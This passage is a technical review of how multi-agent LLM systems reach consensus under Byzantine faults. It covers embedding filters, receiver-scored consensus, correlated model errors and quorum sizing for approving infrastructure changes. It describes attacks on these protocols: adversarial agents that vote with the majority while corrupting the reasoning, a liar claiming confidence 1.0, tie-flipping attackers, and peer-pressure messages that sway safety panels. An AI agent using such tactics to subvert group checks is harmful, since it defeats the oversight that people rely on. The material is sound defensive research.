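Honest agents can therefore sign identical fingerprints even if no two of their texts match. This requires every agent to compute exactly the same embeddings. When Xu and colleagues encoded the same texts a second time, some numbers in the embeddings differed by up to 0.00000036. Such a difference rarely matters, but if a number is right on the boundary between two rounded values, the fingerprints will be completely different.

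A bigger problem is that the filter can't separate honest texts from dishonest ones. Xu and colleagues had attackers vote with the honest majority but corrupt the reasoning, for example by extending a finding to a longer period than the evidence covered. In a pilot with 40 such attacks on ten claims, 70% to 100% of the texts passed the filter, depending on the type of attack. All the signed results included corrupted reasoning.

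Honest agents vary too much in how they write for a distance limit to separate their texts from attacks. The embeddings of 90% of honest texts lay within 0.99 radians of the centre of the honest group, while the typical attack lay between 0.58 and 0.85 radians from it. Any limit that keeps 90% of the honest texts therefore also lets in the typical attack. Trimming filters have the same weakness when honest readings are far apart. Wolf and colleagues' defence had an easier task because their deceptive agent argued for a different conclusion.

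Xu and colleagues got better results with a much cruder test, which measured how many words each text shared with the vocabulary that most of the other agents used. With a threshold that rejected 5% of honest texts, this test caught between 38% and 80% of the attacks, compared with 0% to 8% for the embeddings. The paper gives the size of this study as 50 claims in some places and ten in others. An attacker could defeat the test by using the same words to say something false, but Xu and colleagues did not try this attack.

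Limiting agents to short answers helped more than any choice of filter. In a small study on eight claims, agents wrote either a free explanation or an answer of at most six words. With short answers, the median distance of honest texts from their centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while the median for attacks stayed at about 0.7. But honest answers this close together are nearly identical strings, so a program can compare them directly without embeddings.

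The protocol's strongest guarantee also comes from the part of the message that a program can count, the verdict. Xu and colleagues found that two attackers could reverse the outcome. In one case, honest agents voted five to three for "insufficient", but both attackers voted "support", and the protocol's fixed rule for ties chose "support". Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevents this attack. Requiring a lead of more than f votes guarantees that the winner is also the most common verdict among honest agents, because it would still lead after f dishonest votes were removed. With this stricter rule, the protocol reached a decision on 72% of claims instead of 90%. Xu and colleagues prove that a version with equally strict rules for the embeddings approves exactly the same verdicts as a vote count that ignores them.

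### Scores from the receiver

In Self-Anchored Consensus, which *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes, each agent judges the messages it receives. A sender's stated confidence then has no effect. Before the first round, every agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. Each round has five steps:

1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
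2. It scores every answer it receives. A prompt instructs its model to solve the problem independently, compare the results and return a number from 0, for "clearly incorrect", to 1, for "clearly correct". If the model returns no usable number, the score is 0.5.
3. It finds the answers that scored lower than its own and discards the f lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
4. Its model receives its current answer and the remaining ones, sorted by score. The prompt says to prefer answers with higher scores, but to keep the current answer if it seems correct. The model then writes a new answer.
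5. The agent scores its new answer in the same way as before.

After a fixed number of rounds, each agent's current answer becomes its final one. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice per round, so seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once.

The filter is modelled on W-MSR, but an agent discards only low scores, because a high score is not suspicious. The network has to be (f + 1)-robust, a weaker condition than the (2f + 1)-robustness that W-MSR needs. This condition ensures that each agent has at least one answer left after filtering, and that information from at least one agent can still reach all the others. The proof does not rule out that this agent is malicious.

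The method's main formal property is that if a reliable agent has at most f faulty neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer, including its own. If the agent discards f answers but keeps one from a faulty neighbour, at most f − 1 of the discarded answers came from faulty neighbours. At least one therefore came from a reliable agent, and it scored no higher than the one the agent kept. If the agent discards fewer than f answers, all those it keeps score at least as high as its own.

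This does not guarantee that the agents will agree or that their answers will be right. The property can also fail for an agent that is mistaken. If such an agent scores its own answer 0.2, a liar's answer 0.3 and every reliable answer 0.9, it discards nothing, because none scores below its own.

### A liar with a confidence of 1.0

The Self-Anchored Consensus paper also compares its method with the version of CP-WBFT that uses stated confidence. In most tests, four of the seven agents ran on a stronger model, two ran on a weaker model and one was an adversary. The adversary kept sending an answer to an unrelated question, with a stated confidence of 1.0. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents on a complete network, before and after six rounds. The average includes the adversary, so it would normally be about 86% even if the other six agents were always right.

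| Task and models | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| School competition maths, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| AIME 2025 maths contest, two versions of Qwen3-4B | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 maths contest, four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three adversaries | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

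CP-WBFT's collapse is expected under its rules, because an agent that claims a confidence of 1.0 always outranks one that reports any doubt. A single adversary defeated the method, which had been reported to tolerate six malicious agents out of seven. The commonsense test had only 30 questions, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

The results are less informative about how good Self-Anchored Consensus is. Its designers chose an attack that exploits CP-WBFT's specific weakness, and did not compare either method with a simple vote. In the HMMT-25 test, a vote would have done better. The four GPT-5.6-sol agents solved every problem before exchanging any messages, so they would have won every vote by at least four to three. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the majority was right on 93.3% of the problems.

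The adversary's answers were also unusually easy to reject. An agent can often tell that an answer belongs to a different question even if it doesn't know the right answer. A plausible wrong answer is harder to detect, because the agent has to solve the problem or find the error. The designers acknowledge that the method depends on the agents' ability to judge answers. An overconfident agent may give its neighbours' correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong, even if all its neighbours are reliable.

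## Do LLM agents fail independently?

Suppose five voters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All five are right 33% of the time, exactly four are right 41% of the time, and exactly three are right 20% of the time, so the majority is right 94% of the time. With nine such voters, the majority is right 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that the majority's accuracy keeps rising toward 100% as more independent voters join, provided each is right more than half the time.

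Now suppose that one question in ten misleads all five voters. On the other questions, each voter is right 89% of the time and errs independently. Each voter is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 89% of the time. Adding voters can't raise that above 90%, because they all get the misleading questions wrong.

### Two frozen sensors against one

On 5 November 2014, two of the three identical angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 froze about eight minutes after take-off from Bilbao, according to the German accident investigators, BFU (2015). The sensors measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the two stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees.

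The flight control computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers used only those two. Both were frozen, but they passed because their readings nearly agreed. As the aircraft gained speed, the angle that triggers its stall protection fell below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was the only one still working.

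The commander stopped the descent by pulling back hard on the stick. The crew had to keep pulling for most of an hour, until technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit connected to one of the frozen sensors. This disabled the protection, and the aircraft landed safely. Taking the median of the three readings would not have helped, because two of them were wrong.

Seven people had died six years earlier after a similar fault on XL Airways Germany flight 888T. FlightGlobal reports that a maintenance company rinsed the aircraft with water without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude three days later. The crew then flew a low-speed test near Perpignan. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors had disabled the stall protection, and the aircraft stalled and fell into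 the sea. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the official report also blames the crew's lack of training for such flights.

In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France flight 447. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the air data, as designed. Rejecting bad data is cautious, but it left the pilots without reliable airspeed. The plane then crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

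### Twenty-seven programs

Identical sensors exposed to the same weather can fail together. Engineers hoped to avoid the equivalent problem in software by having separate teams write programs for the same job. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

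Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that the same awkward inputs exposed. The second mechanism matters for language models too, because two models that share no code can still fail on the same questions if those questions are hard for both. A vote among three diverse programs may still beat a single program, but the experiment shows that we can't calculate the benefit by multiplying their failure rates.

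### How many votes a panel is worth

Correlation can be turned into an effective number of voters. Let each voter's error be a variable with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two voters. The average error of n voters then has the variance

(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

The first term in the brackets comes from the n individual variances and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. For m independent voters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

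m = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians know this formula from Leslie Kish, who used it to correct for interviewing people who live near each other. The n voters count as n independent voters when ρ = 0 and as one when ρ = 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 a thousand voters count as fewer than ten independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model got 1,000 pairs of sentences and had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the choice of most of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

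9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. At this correlation the limit is 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges join. Kohli presents this as a ceiling for any panel of current models, but that is too strong, because it assumes that every new judge would be as correlated with the others as the existing nine.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine chose the same label, they were wrong 9% of the time.

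The judges' errors could be correlated partly because every judge does worse on hard questions. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators had disagreed. The average correlation dropped to 0.06, so difficulty in this sense explains only a small part of the original correlation. Some "wrong" answers may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

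The result was similar on two other sets of language questions (2.35 and 2.48 effective votes) and on a test of which of two chatbot replies is better (1.99). In all three, the best single judge beat the panel. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped. Human panels had more effective votes, between four and six, although Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels at random from the pool of annotations rather than tracking individual annotators.

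### Which models share their errors

The nine judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more alike from one model to another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with one third if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models would be expected to agree more often than random picking predicts. Whatever its cause,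 this agreement makes voting less effective, because voting works best when wrong answers are split among many options.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement. Kim and colleagues found the effect of accuracy even after accounting for shared developers and, on the Hugging Face data, shared architectures. They also found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although no public information links the two models.

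*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured the correlation between models' decisions to approve or reject. The study collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. It treats each vote as the result of a hidden score that falls above or below a cutoff, and estimates the correlation between two models' hidden scores. Among open models from different families, this correlation was about 0.6.

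That number isn't directly comparable with Kohli's 0.391, because correlations between hidden scores are higher than correlations between the resulting errors. For two models that are each wrong half the time, a correlation of 0.6 between hidden scores corresponds to about 0.41 between errors, so the two studies roughly agree.

The hidden-score model also gives a limit for very large committees. Part of each score is common to all voters and part is individual. As voters join, the individual parts cancel out, but the common part stays. If each voter is right with probability p and the hidden correlation is ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

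Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 14%. An unlimited number of voters would reduce the error rate from 20% to 14% and no further.

### When every model is wrong

Both the effective number of votes and Li and Hai's estimates start from pairs of models. Data on pairs alone can't determine how often a whole group fails. The table shows which of three models, A, B and C, are wrong on each of four questions in two imaginary tests.

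| Question | Wrong in test 1 | Wrong in test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both tests, each model is wrong on half of the questions, and any two models are both wrong on exactly a quarter of them, as they would be if their failures were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and the formula gives three effective votes. But the majority's accuracy differs between the tests. In test 1, all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions, and the majority is right on the other three quarters. In test 2, the three models never all fail together, yet the majority is right on only a quarter of the questions.

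*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this joint failure happens by testing 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition maths problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, would have failed on those problems too.

Chen tried to predict this rate from the correlations between pairs, using a hidden-score model much like Li and Hai's. The prediction was 2.1% with one average correlation and 2.3% with a separate value for each of the more than 2,000 pairs. The prediction was exact by construction for two models, but it fell further below the actual rate as Chen added more.

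The example of the misleading questions shows why. If one question in ten makes every LLM fail, the chance that they all fail is at least 10%, however many there are. A hidden-score model can match how often each pair of LLMs fails together and still miss the effect of these questions, because it spreads the dependence smoothly and so predicts a chance of total failure that shrinks toward zero as LLMs are added.

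Seventeen is a small number of problems, and Chen's 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures runs from 1.7 to 3.4. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, so the true rate of joint failure could be lower. But the pattern also appeared in programming, where all 18 models tested failed on the same 5 of 63 hard problems.

The format of the questions strongly affected how often all the models failed together. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that all 52 models got wrong, but when the same kind of question came without options, every model failed the same 10 of 79. With four options and 52 models, at least one model will almost always guess right, so a multiple-choice test can hide that no model knows the answer. Agents' work is usually closer to the questions without options.

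### A million steps without an error

Voting can also work extremely well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of the moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

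Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh set of agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The system worked as follows:

1. Each agent received the strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position.
2. A program discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or had the wrong format.
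3. The program counted identical replies and kept asking for more until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning position went to the agents for the next move.

If each reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies are the same, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k with probability

1/[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion races, so the chance of any wrong move over a million moves is about 0.1%. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

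The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves. They found no move that it got wrong both times. The success of the full run is stronger evidence, because if the model had consistently preferred a wrong answer at even one of the million positions, the vote would almost certainly have chosen it.

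Errors were not entirely independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. When the researchers kept long or badly formatted replies, more moves got two wrong votes in a row than chance would explain. Discarding these replies removed some of the shared errors before the vote.

The task suited this method unusually well. Every step had one short correct answer, so a program could compare replies exactly. The prompt also gave the agents the strategy, and a mistake in that strategy would have misled all of them. The result shows that voting removes random slips in carrying out instructions, but it is weak evidence about problems where the agents have to work out what to do.

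When many copies of one model vote, they converge on the answer that the model gives most often, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) describe in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a large enough group will nearly always choose the right one. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, adding more copies makes the group more likely to choose that wrong answer.

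One study tested 13 open models in groups of up to 30 agents, with prompts that asked for the answer before the explanation. On school maths problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time. In a group of 30, at least one agent was right 54% of the time, but the group's vote was right barely more often than a single agent. Most of the models' errors on these problems were apparently consistent across agents.

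### Does mixing agents help?

Li and Hai found that the typical correlation between repeated answers from the same model was close to 1, and that taking the majority of three made almost no difference. Drawing more answers from one model is the easiest way to get more votes, but it adds very little.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analyzes 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. On any one question, the answers of two copies of a model varied independently around that model's average. But the average was usually wrong, often by a factor of ten or more, and averaging more answers doesn't remove this shared error. Teams of 30 agents reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single agent. Without the shared error, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

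In the same experiments, raising the sampling temperature changed a team's error by at most about 1%. Three rounds of discussion made the agents' estimates 93% less spread out but did not change their shared error. Their agreement would therefore have badly misled anyone who took it as a sign of accuracy.

There is less evidence on prompts. Kohli tried different wording, a different order of labels and step-by-step reasoning. None of these raised the effective number of votes, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges at once, so the experiment didn't test whether giving each judge a different prompt would help. In the study of numerical estimates, giving each agent its own prompt improved the results slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

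Mixing models from different developers does lower correlation, but it may not do much for accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether a claim is true. If each model accepts a false claim with probability p, both accept it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two agents each fail on 20% of tasks (p = 20%), reducing the correlation between their failures (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both fail on the same task from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving p to 10% lowers it to 4.2%. A more accurate checker is therefore often a better choice than one whose failures are less correlated with those of the agent it checks.

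The measurements fit this arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but this rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

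Chen found a clearer benefit when the models were about equally good. On difficult multiple-choice questions, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality, the majority answer to the same kind of question was on average 10 points less accurate than the answer from the trio's best member. Two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. In the numerical estimates, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced their error by 6.6%, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

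Another option is to compare the agents' arguments instead of counting their votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and has another model judge which branch is better supported. On four benchmarks with small open models, this was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. On school maths problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time. The method can't help with Chen's 17 problems, where no model had the right answer.

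None of these experiments gave agents different sources of data, which would be the closest equivalent to following Marzullo's advice to choose sensors that fail independently. When the A321's crew doubted their instruments, they used a source that didn't depend on the frozen sensors. They confirmed that the airspeed reading was correct by comparing the aircraft's pitch and engine power with values in a handbook.

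## What does a quorum's approval prove if honest members can all be wrong?

*The Honest Quorum Problem* describes a case in which agents that all followed the protocol gave a service account write access that broke a security rule. Their signatures prove that a quorum approved this exact change and that no conflicting change can also have a quorum, but not that the change was safe.

He and Yu use the term "epistemic fault" for a wrong judgement by an agent that follows the protocol. Such faults are possible here because the agents rely on their own judgement, for example when nobody has written a complete rule for which changes are safe.

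### Three conditions on the size of a quorum

An agent can wrongly approve a bad change, which threatens safety, or fail to approve a good one, which threatens liveness, so He and Yu set a separate limit for each error. The first limit, e, is the largest number of honest agents that wrongly approve the same bad change. The second, u, is the largest number of honest agents that fail to give a good change a usable approval because they reject it, abstain, time out or reply in a form that the program can't match with the other votes.

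With n agents, of which at most f are Byzantine, the quorum size q has to meet three conditions:

1. **q > f + e.** A bad change can get f approvals from Byzantine agents and e from honest ones, and these must not be enough.
2. **q > (n + f)/2.** Any two quorums then share at least one honest agent, which rules out two conflicting approvals.
3. **q ≤ n − f − u.** Byzantine agents may withhold their votes, so a good change can count on only n − f − u approvals.

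Suppose n = 13, f = 2, e = 5 and u = 2. The first condition requires q to be more than 7, the second requires more than 7.5, and the third allows at most 9, so the designer can choose 8 or 9. If e rises to 7, no value of q works, because a bad change could get nine approvals and a good one can count on only nine.

If honest agents never make mistakes, e and u are both zero. The second and third conditions then require n to be greater than 3f. When n = 3f + 1, the only possible quorum size is 2f + 1, the same as in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance.

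The second condition doesn't contain e, because a mistaken honest agent still votes only once. A designer who treated all mistaken agents as Byzantine would need more agents. With f = 2 and e = 5, the classical rule would require 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 agents, while 12 are enough to meet the three conditions.

Support for a change can be unusable for trivial reasons. For example, two agents may write the same access rule with its fields in different orders. A program that compares digital fingerprints of the two texts will count them as votes for different changes unless it first puts the fields in a standard order.

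### Estimating the two limits

The limit e depends on which agents vote, what they vote on and what information they have. He and Yu propose to measure it by having the group vote on many changes whose safety is known, counting the wrong approvals for each bad change, and choosing a limit that these counts rarely exceed. They estimate u in the same way from good changes.

The paper illustrates the calculation with invented numbers for two groups of seven agents, with f = 1. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so safety requires all seven votes, but liveness allows a quorum of at most four. Seven agents from three model families have e = 2 and u = 1, so a quorum of q = 5 satisfies both requirements. The paper contains no measurements of e or u for real agents.

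Showing that failures are rare takes a very large test. If none of 500 bad changes gets more than e wrong approvals, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million, with the same confidence, would take about three million bad changes with no failures.

A test on typical changes also gives little protection against an adversary who picks the cases. Suppose one in a thousand bad changes fools more than e honest agents. This rarely matters in routine work, but an attacker who finds such a change can submit it every time. The limit would then have to hold for every change the attacker could choose, as He and Yu acknowledge, and testing a sample can't establish that.

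Estimates can also go out of date. He and Yu suggest that they typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, a tool or a set of reference documents changes. Until the group passes a new test, decisions would go to a human or need a higher threshold. But a company that provides a model over the internet may update it without telling its customers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) similarly advises designers to remeasure an automated checker's error rates whenever the model that produces the answers changes. An unchanged checker can still do worse on a new model's mistakes.

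### Why a vote count can't establish truth

No rule based only on votes and signatures can guarantee that an approved change is safe, as He and Yu prove. Suppose a rule accepts a change when eight particular agents approve it. All eight could be right that the change is safe, or all eight could be wrong because of a fact that their messages don't reveal. The votes and signatures are identical in both cases, so the rule accepts the change either way.

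A guarantee therefore needs something more, such as independent evidence, a program that can determine whether the change is safe, or a justified limit on wrong approvals. The three conditions use such a limit.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but votes can still be good evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed changes are unsafe, and the group approves 80% of the safe changes and 5% of the unsafe ones. It would approve 720 safe changes and 5 unsafe ones, so about 0.7% of approved changes would be unsafe, compared with 10% of all proposed changes.

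Adding copies of the same agent may not make the unsafe share of approvals much smaller. If all the copies share a blind spot and approve the same 5% of unsafe changes, and there are enough copies to form a quorum by themselves, the group will approve at least that 5%. For example, if 100 of 1,000 proposed changes are unsafe, the group will approve at least 5 of them. Even if it also approves all 900 safe changes, 5 of its 905 approvals, or about 0.55%, will be unsafe.

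Adding more copies doesn't make an impossible quorum possible either. In the example with 13 agents and e = 7, adding a fourteenth agent that shares the blind spot raises e to 8, so there is still no value of q that works. The fourteenth agent would be enough if e stayed at 7.

Agents from different companies may share fewer blind spots, but a designer has to measure whether they do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that three leading models from different companies made the same error 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

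### Five reviewers and one stale feed

Agents can also fail together because they use the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of five reviewers, three of whom must approve a change. If three reviewers read the same stale data feed, that one fault can mislead enough reviewers to approve a bad change, even if all five run on different models.

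The paper defines a fault domain as the set of reviewers that one fault can reach. It measures a group's resilience by the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve a change. If a change needs m approvals and no fault reaches more than r reviewers, this number is at least m/r, rounded up. With three required approvals, one fault is enough if all three reviewers share a source, at least two are needed if no more than two reviewers share any source, and three are needed if each reviewer has a separate source.

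Adding reviewers without raising the threshold can't increase this number. If the group grows from five to seven but still needs only three approvals, the same three misled reviewers can approve the change. Raising the threshold to four would help, because at least one approval would have to come from a reviewer who doesn't use the stale feed. The designer could also give one of the three a different source.

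Data centres have a similar problem. If all three copies of a file are in one rack, a single power failure can make them all unavailable. Storage systems therefore record which rack, power supply and zone each machine belongs to, and spread the copies across different ones.

Fault domains are harder to identify for agents. A machine usually stays in its rack, but an agent may use different sources for every decision. Two data services that look separate can also read from the same database, which makes them a single fault domain. He and Yu propose a program that reconstructs each reviewer's sources from logs and blocks an approval if too few faults could have caused it. The program treats unknown sources as shared, but it can still overestimate resilience if the logs are incomplete or forged.

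The number of faults also doesn't give the probability that a quorum will approve something wrong. A reviewer with stale data may still notice a problem, whereas a machine without power is certainly unavailable. Reviewers with separate sources may independently make mistakes that coincide.

### What the simulations assume

Proofs and simulations by He and Yu support the idea. In one set of simulations, two of three reviewers had to approve a change, and a fault affected one data source. When all three reviewers shared that source, they approved 97.3% of unsafe changes if they were copies of one model and 96.8% if they were different models. Three copies of one model with separate sources approved only 6.7%.

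These results mostly follow from the assumptions. The simulated reviewers were random draws, and the researchers chose how likely a fault was to mislead each one. They also left out faults within the models, so the comparison couldn't show any benefit from using different models to avoid them.

In another simulation, a stale feed misled a single reviewer 94% of the time. If reviewers erred independently at that rate, a majority of three would be wrong 99.0% of the time, and a majority of seven 99.96% of the time. Voting makes a wrong decision more likely here because each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right.

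The paper also provides 120 tasks for testing live agents, but no results from them. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. The copy is still handling three queries, but a faulty monitoring feed shows none. The network traffic and the database's own status report both show that the copy is in use. If two of three reviewers get these sources and act on them correctly, they outvote the one who reads the faulty feed.

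### Tests on live models

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, the same two researchers (He and Yu, 2026) had already tested live models in a related system, using synthetic changes to databases, access rights and cloud servers. The main test included 120 unsafe changes, each judged five times. A single agent that reviewed its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes. A quorum of agents running on one model approved 21.0%, and a mixed quorum approved 0.3%.

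The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from using different models, because the mixed quorum's agents also had specialist roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and could sometimes veto a change. When all the agents had the same general instructions, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 14.8%. The single-model quorum also used only a small, fast model, while the models available to the mixed quorum included two of the strongest.

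He and Yu then simulated stronger correlation between the agents' errors. With full correlation, the mixed quorum's rate of unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. An independent test would be more convincing, because He and Yu don't name the models, and they wrote the test cases and decided which changes were unsafe.

Hu and Qu (2026) independently tested a similar problem in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*. Six open models first decided alone whether a text was harmful. They then judged it again after a message in which six fictional colleagues all gave the wrong verdict. In a control condition, the colleagues abstained. The panel flagged a text as harmful if at least four of the six models judged it harmful.

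The table shows how often harmless texts were flagged.

| What the models had in front of them | Average model | Panel of six |
|---|---|---|
| The text only | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| The text and six abstentions | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| The text and six false verdicts of "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduced false alarms in the first two conditions but increased them in the third. One of the harmless texts asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged it alone, but unsafe after the shared message. Hu and Qu found that the models' individual error rates explained the panel's result, without any further correlation between their errors. The message had made most of the models so likely to be wrong that a vote could no longer help.

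The effect was much weaker in the other direction. When the colleagues wrongly called harmful texts safe, the average model missed 22.1% of them, up from 8.2% when the colleagues abstained, but the panel's miss rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. In a system that approves changes, this pattern would mainly raise u, so the agents would block many good changes but approve few additional bad ones.

These results may not carry over to a stale feed. The message contained only opinions, which a model has some reason to doubt, while an outdated measurement can look normal. The six models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the proprietary models that Hu and Qu tested varied widely in their reactions. The experiment supports the idea that a shared input can make a vote fail, but it doesn't measure how often stale data would lead a quorum to approve something dangerous.

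### Checks from outside the group

In the database task, a copy is safe to delete if it has no active queries and is less than five seconds behind the original. A program that can measure both conditions doesn't need a vote. It should query the database directly, because a check that relies on the faulty feed will give the same wrong answer as the reviewers. It should also run immediately before the deletion, since a new query could arrive after the vote.

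Tests and formal proofs are also external checks. Either can confirm a right answer that only one agent found. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) points out that such an answer can never win a vote.

Without an external check, more votes may add little evidence that an answer is right. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of polling models on five truthfulness benchmarks. Polling did not consistently improve accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. They contrast this with mathematics and programming, where external checks can reliably filter out wrong answers.

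A second language model can share the first one's mistakes, so it is not an external check in this sense, and it may even do worse than a vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways to choose among 12 answers from one strong model. A method based on agreement between different models beat a single model acting as the checker by 9.6 percentage points on one benchmark. On problems from the 2024 AIME maths contest, the agreement method chose a correct answer whenever the 12 candidates included one. Votes can therefore work well when the voters make different mistakes, but the study also found that shared errors limited how accurate the vote could be.

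External checks also miss some errors. In the tests for *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, a program with fixed rules approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes, more than the single agent did. It had rules against obvious dangers, such as opening administrative access to the public internet. But it received only the formal request and a few labels, so it missed dangers that depended on the situation. For example, deleting old backup files is usually harmless, but not if they contain the only usable copy of a database. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem states what people meant to prove.

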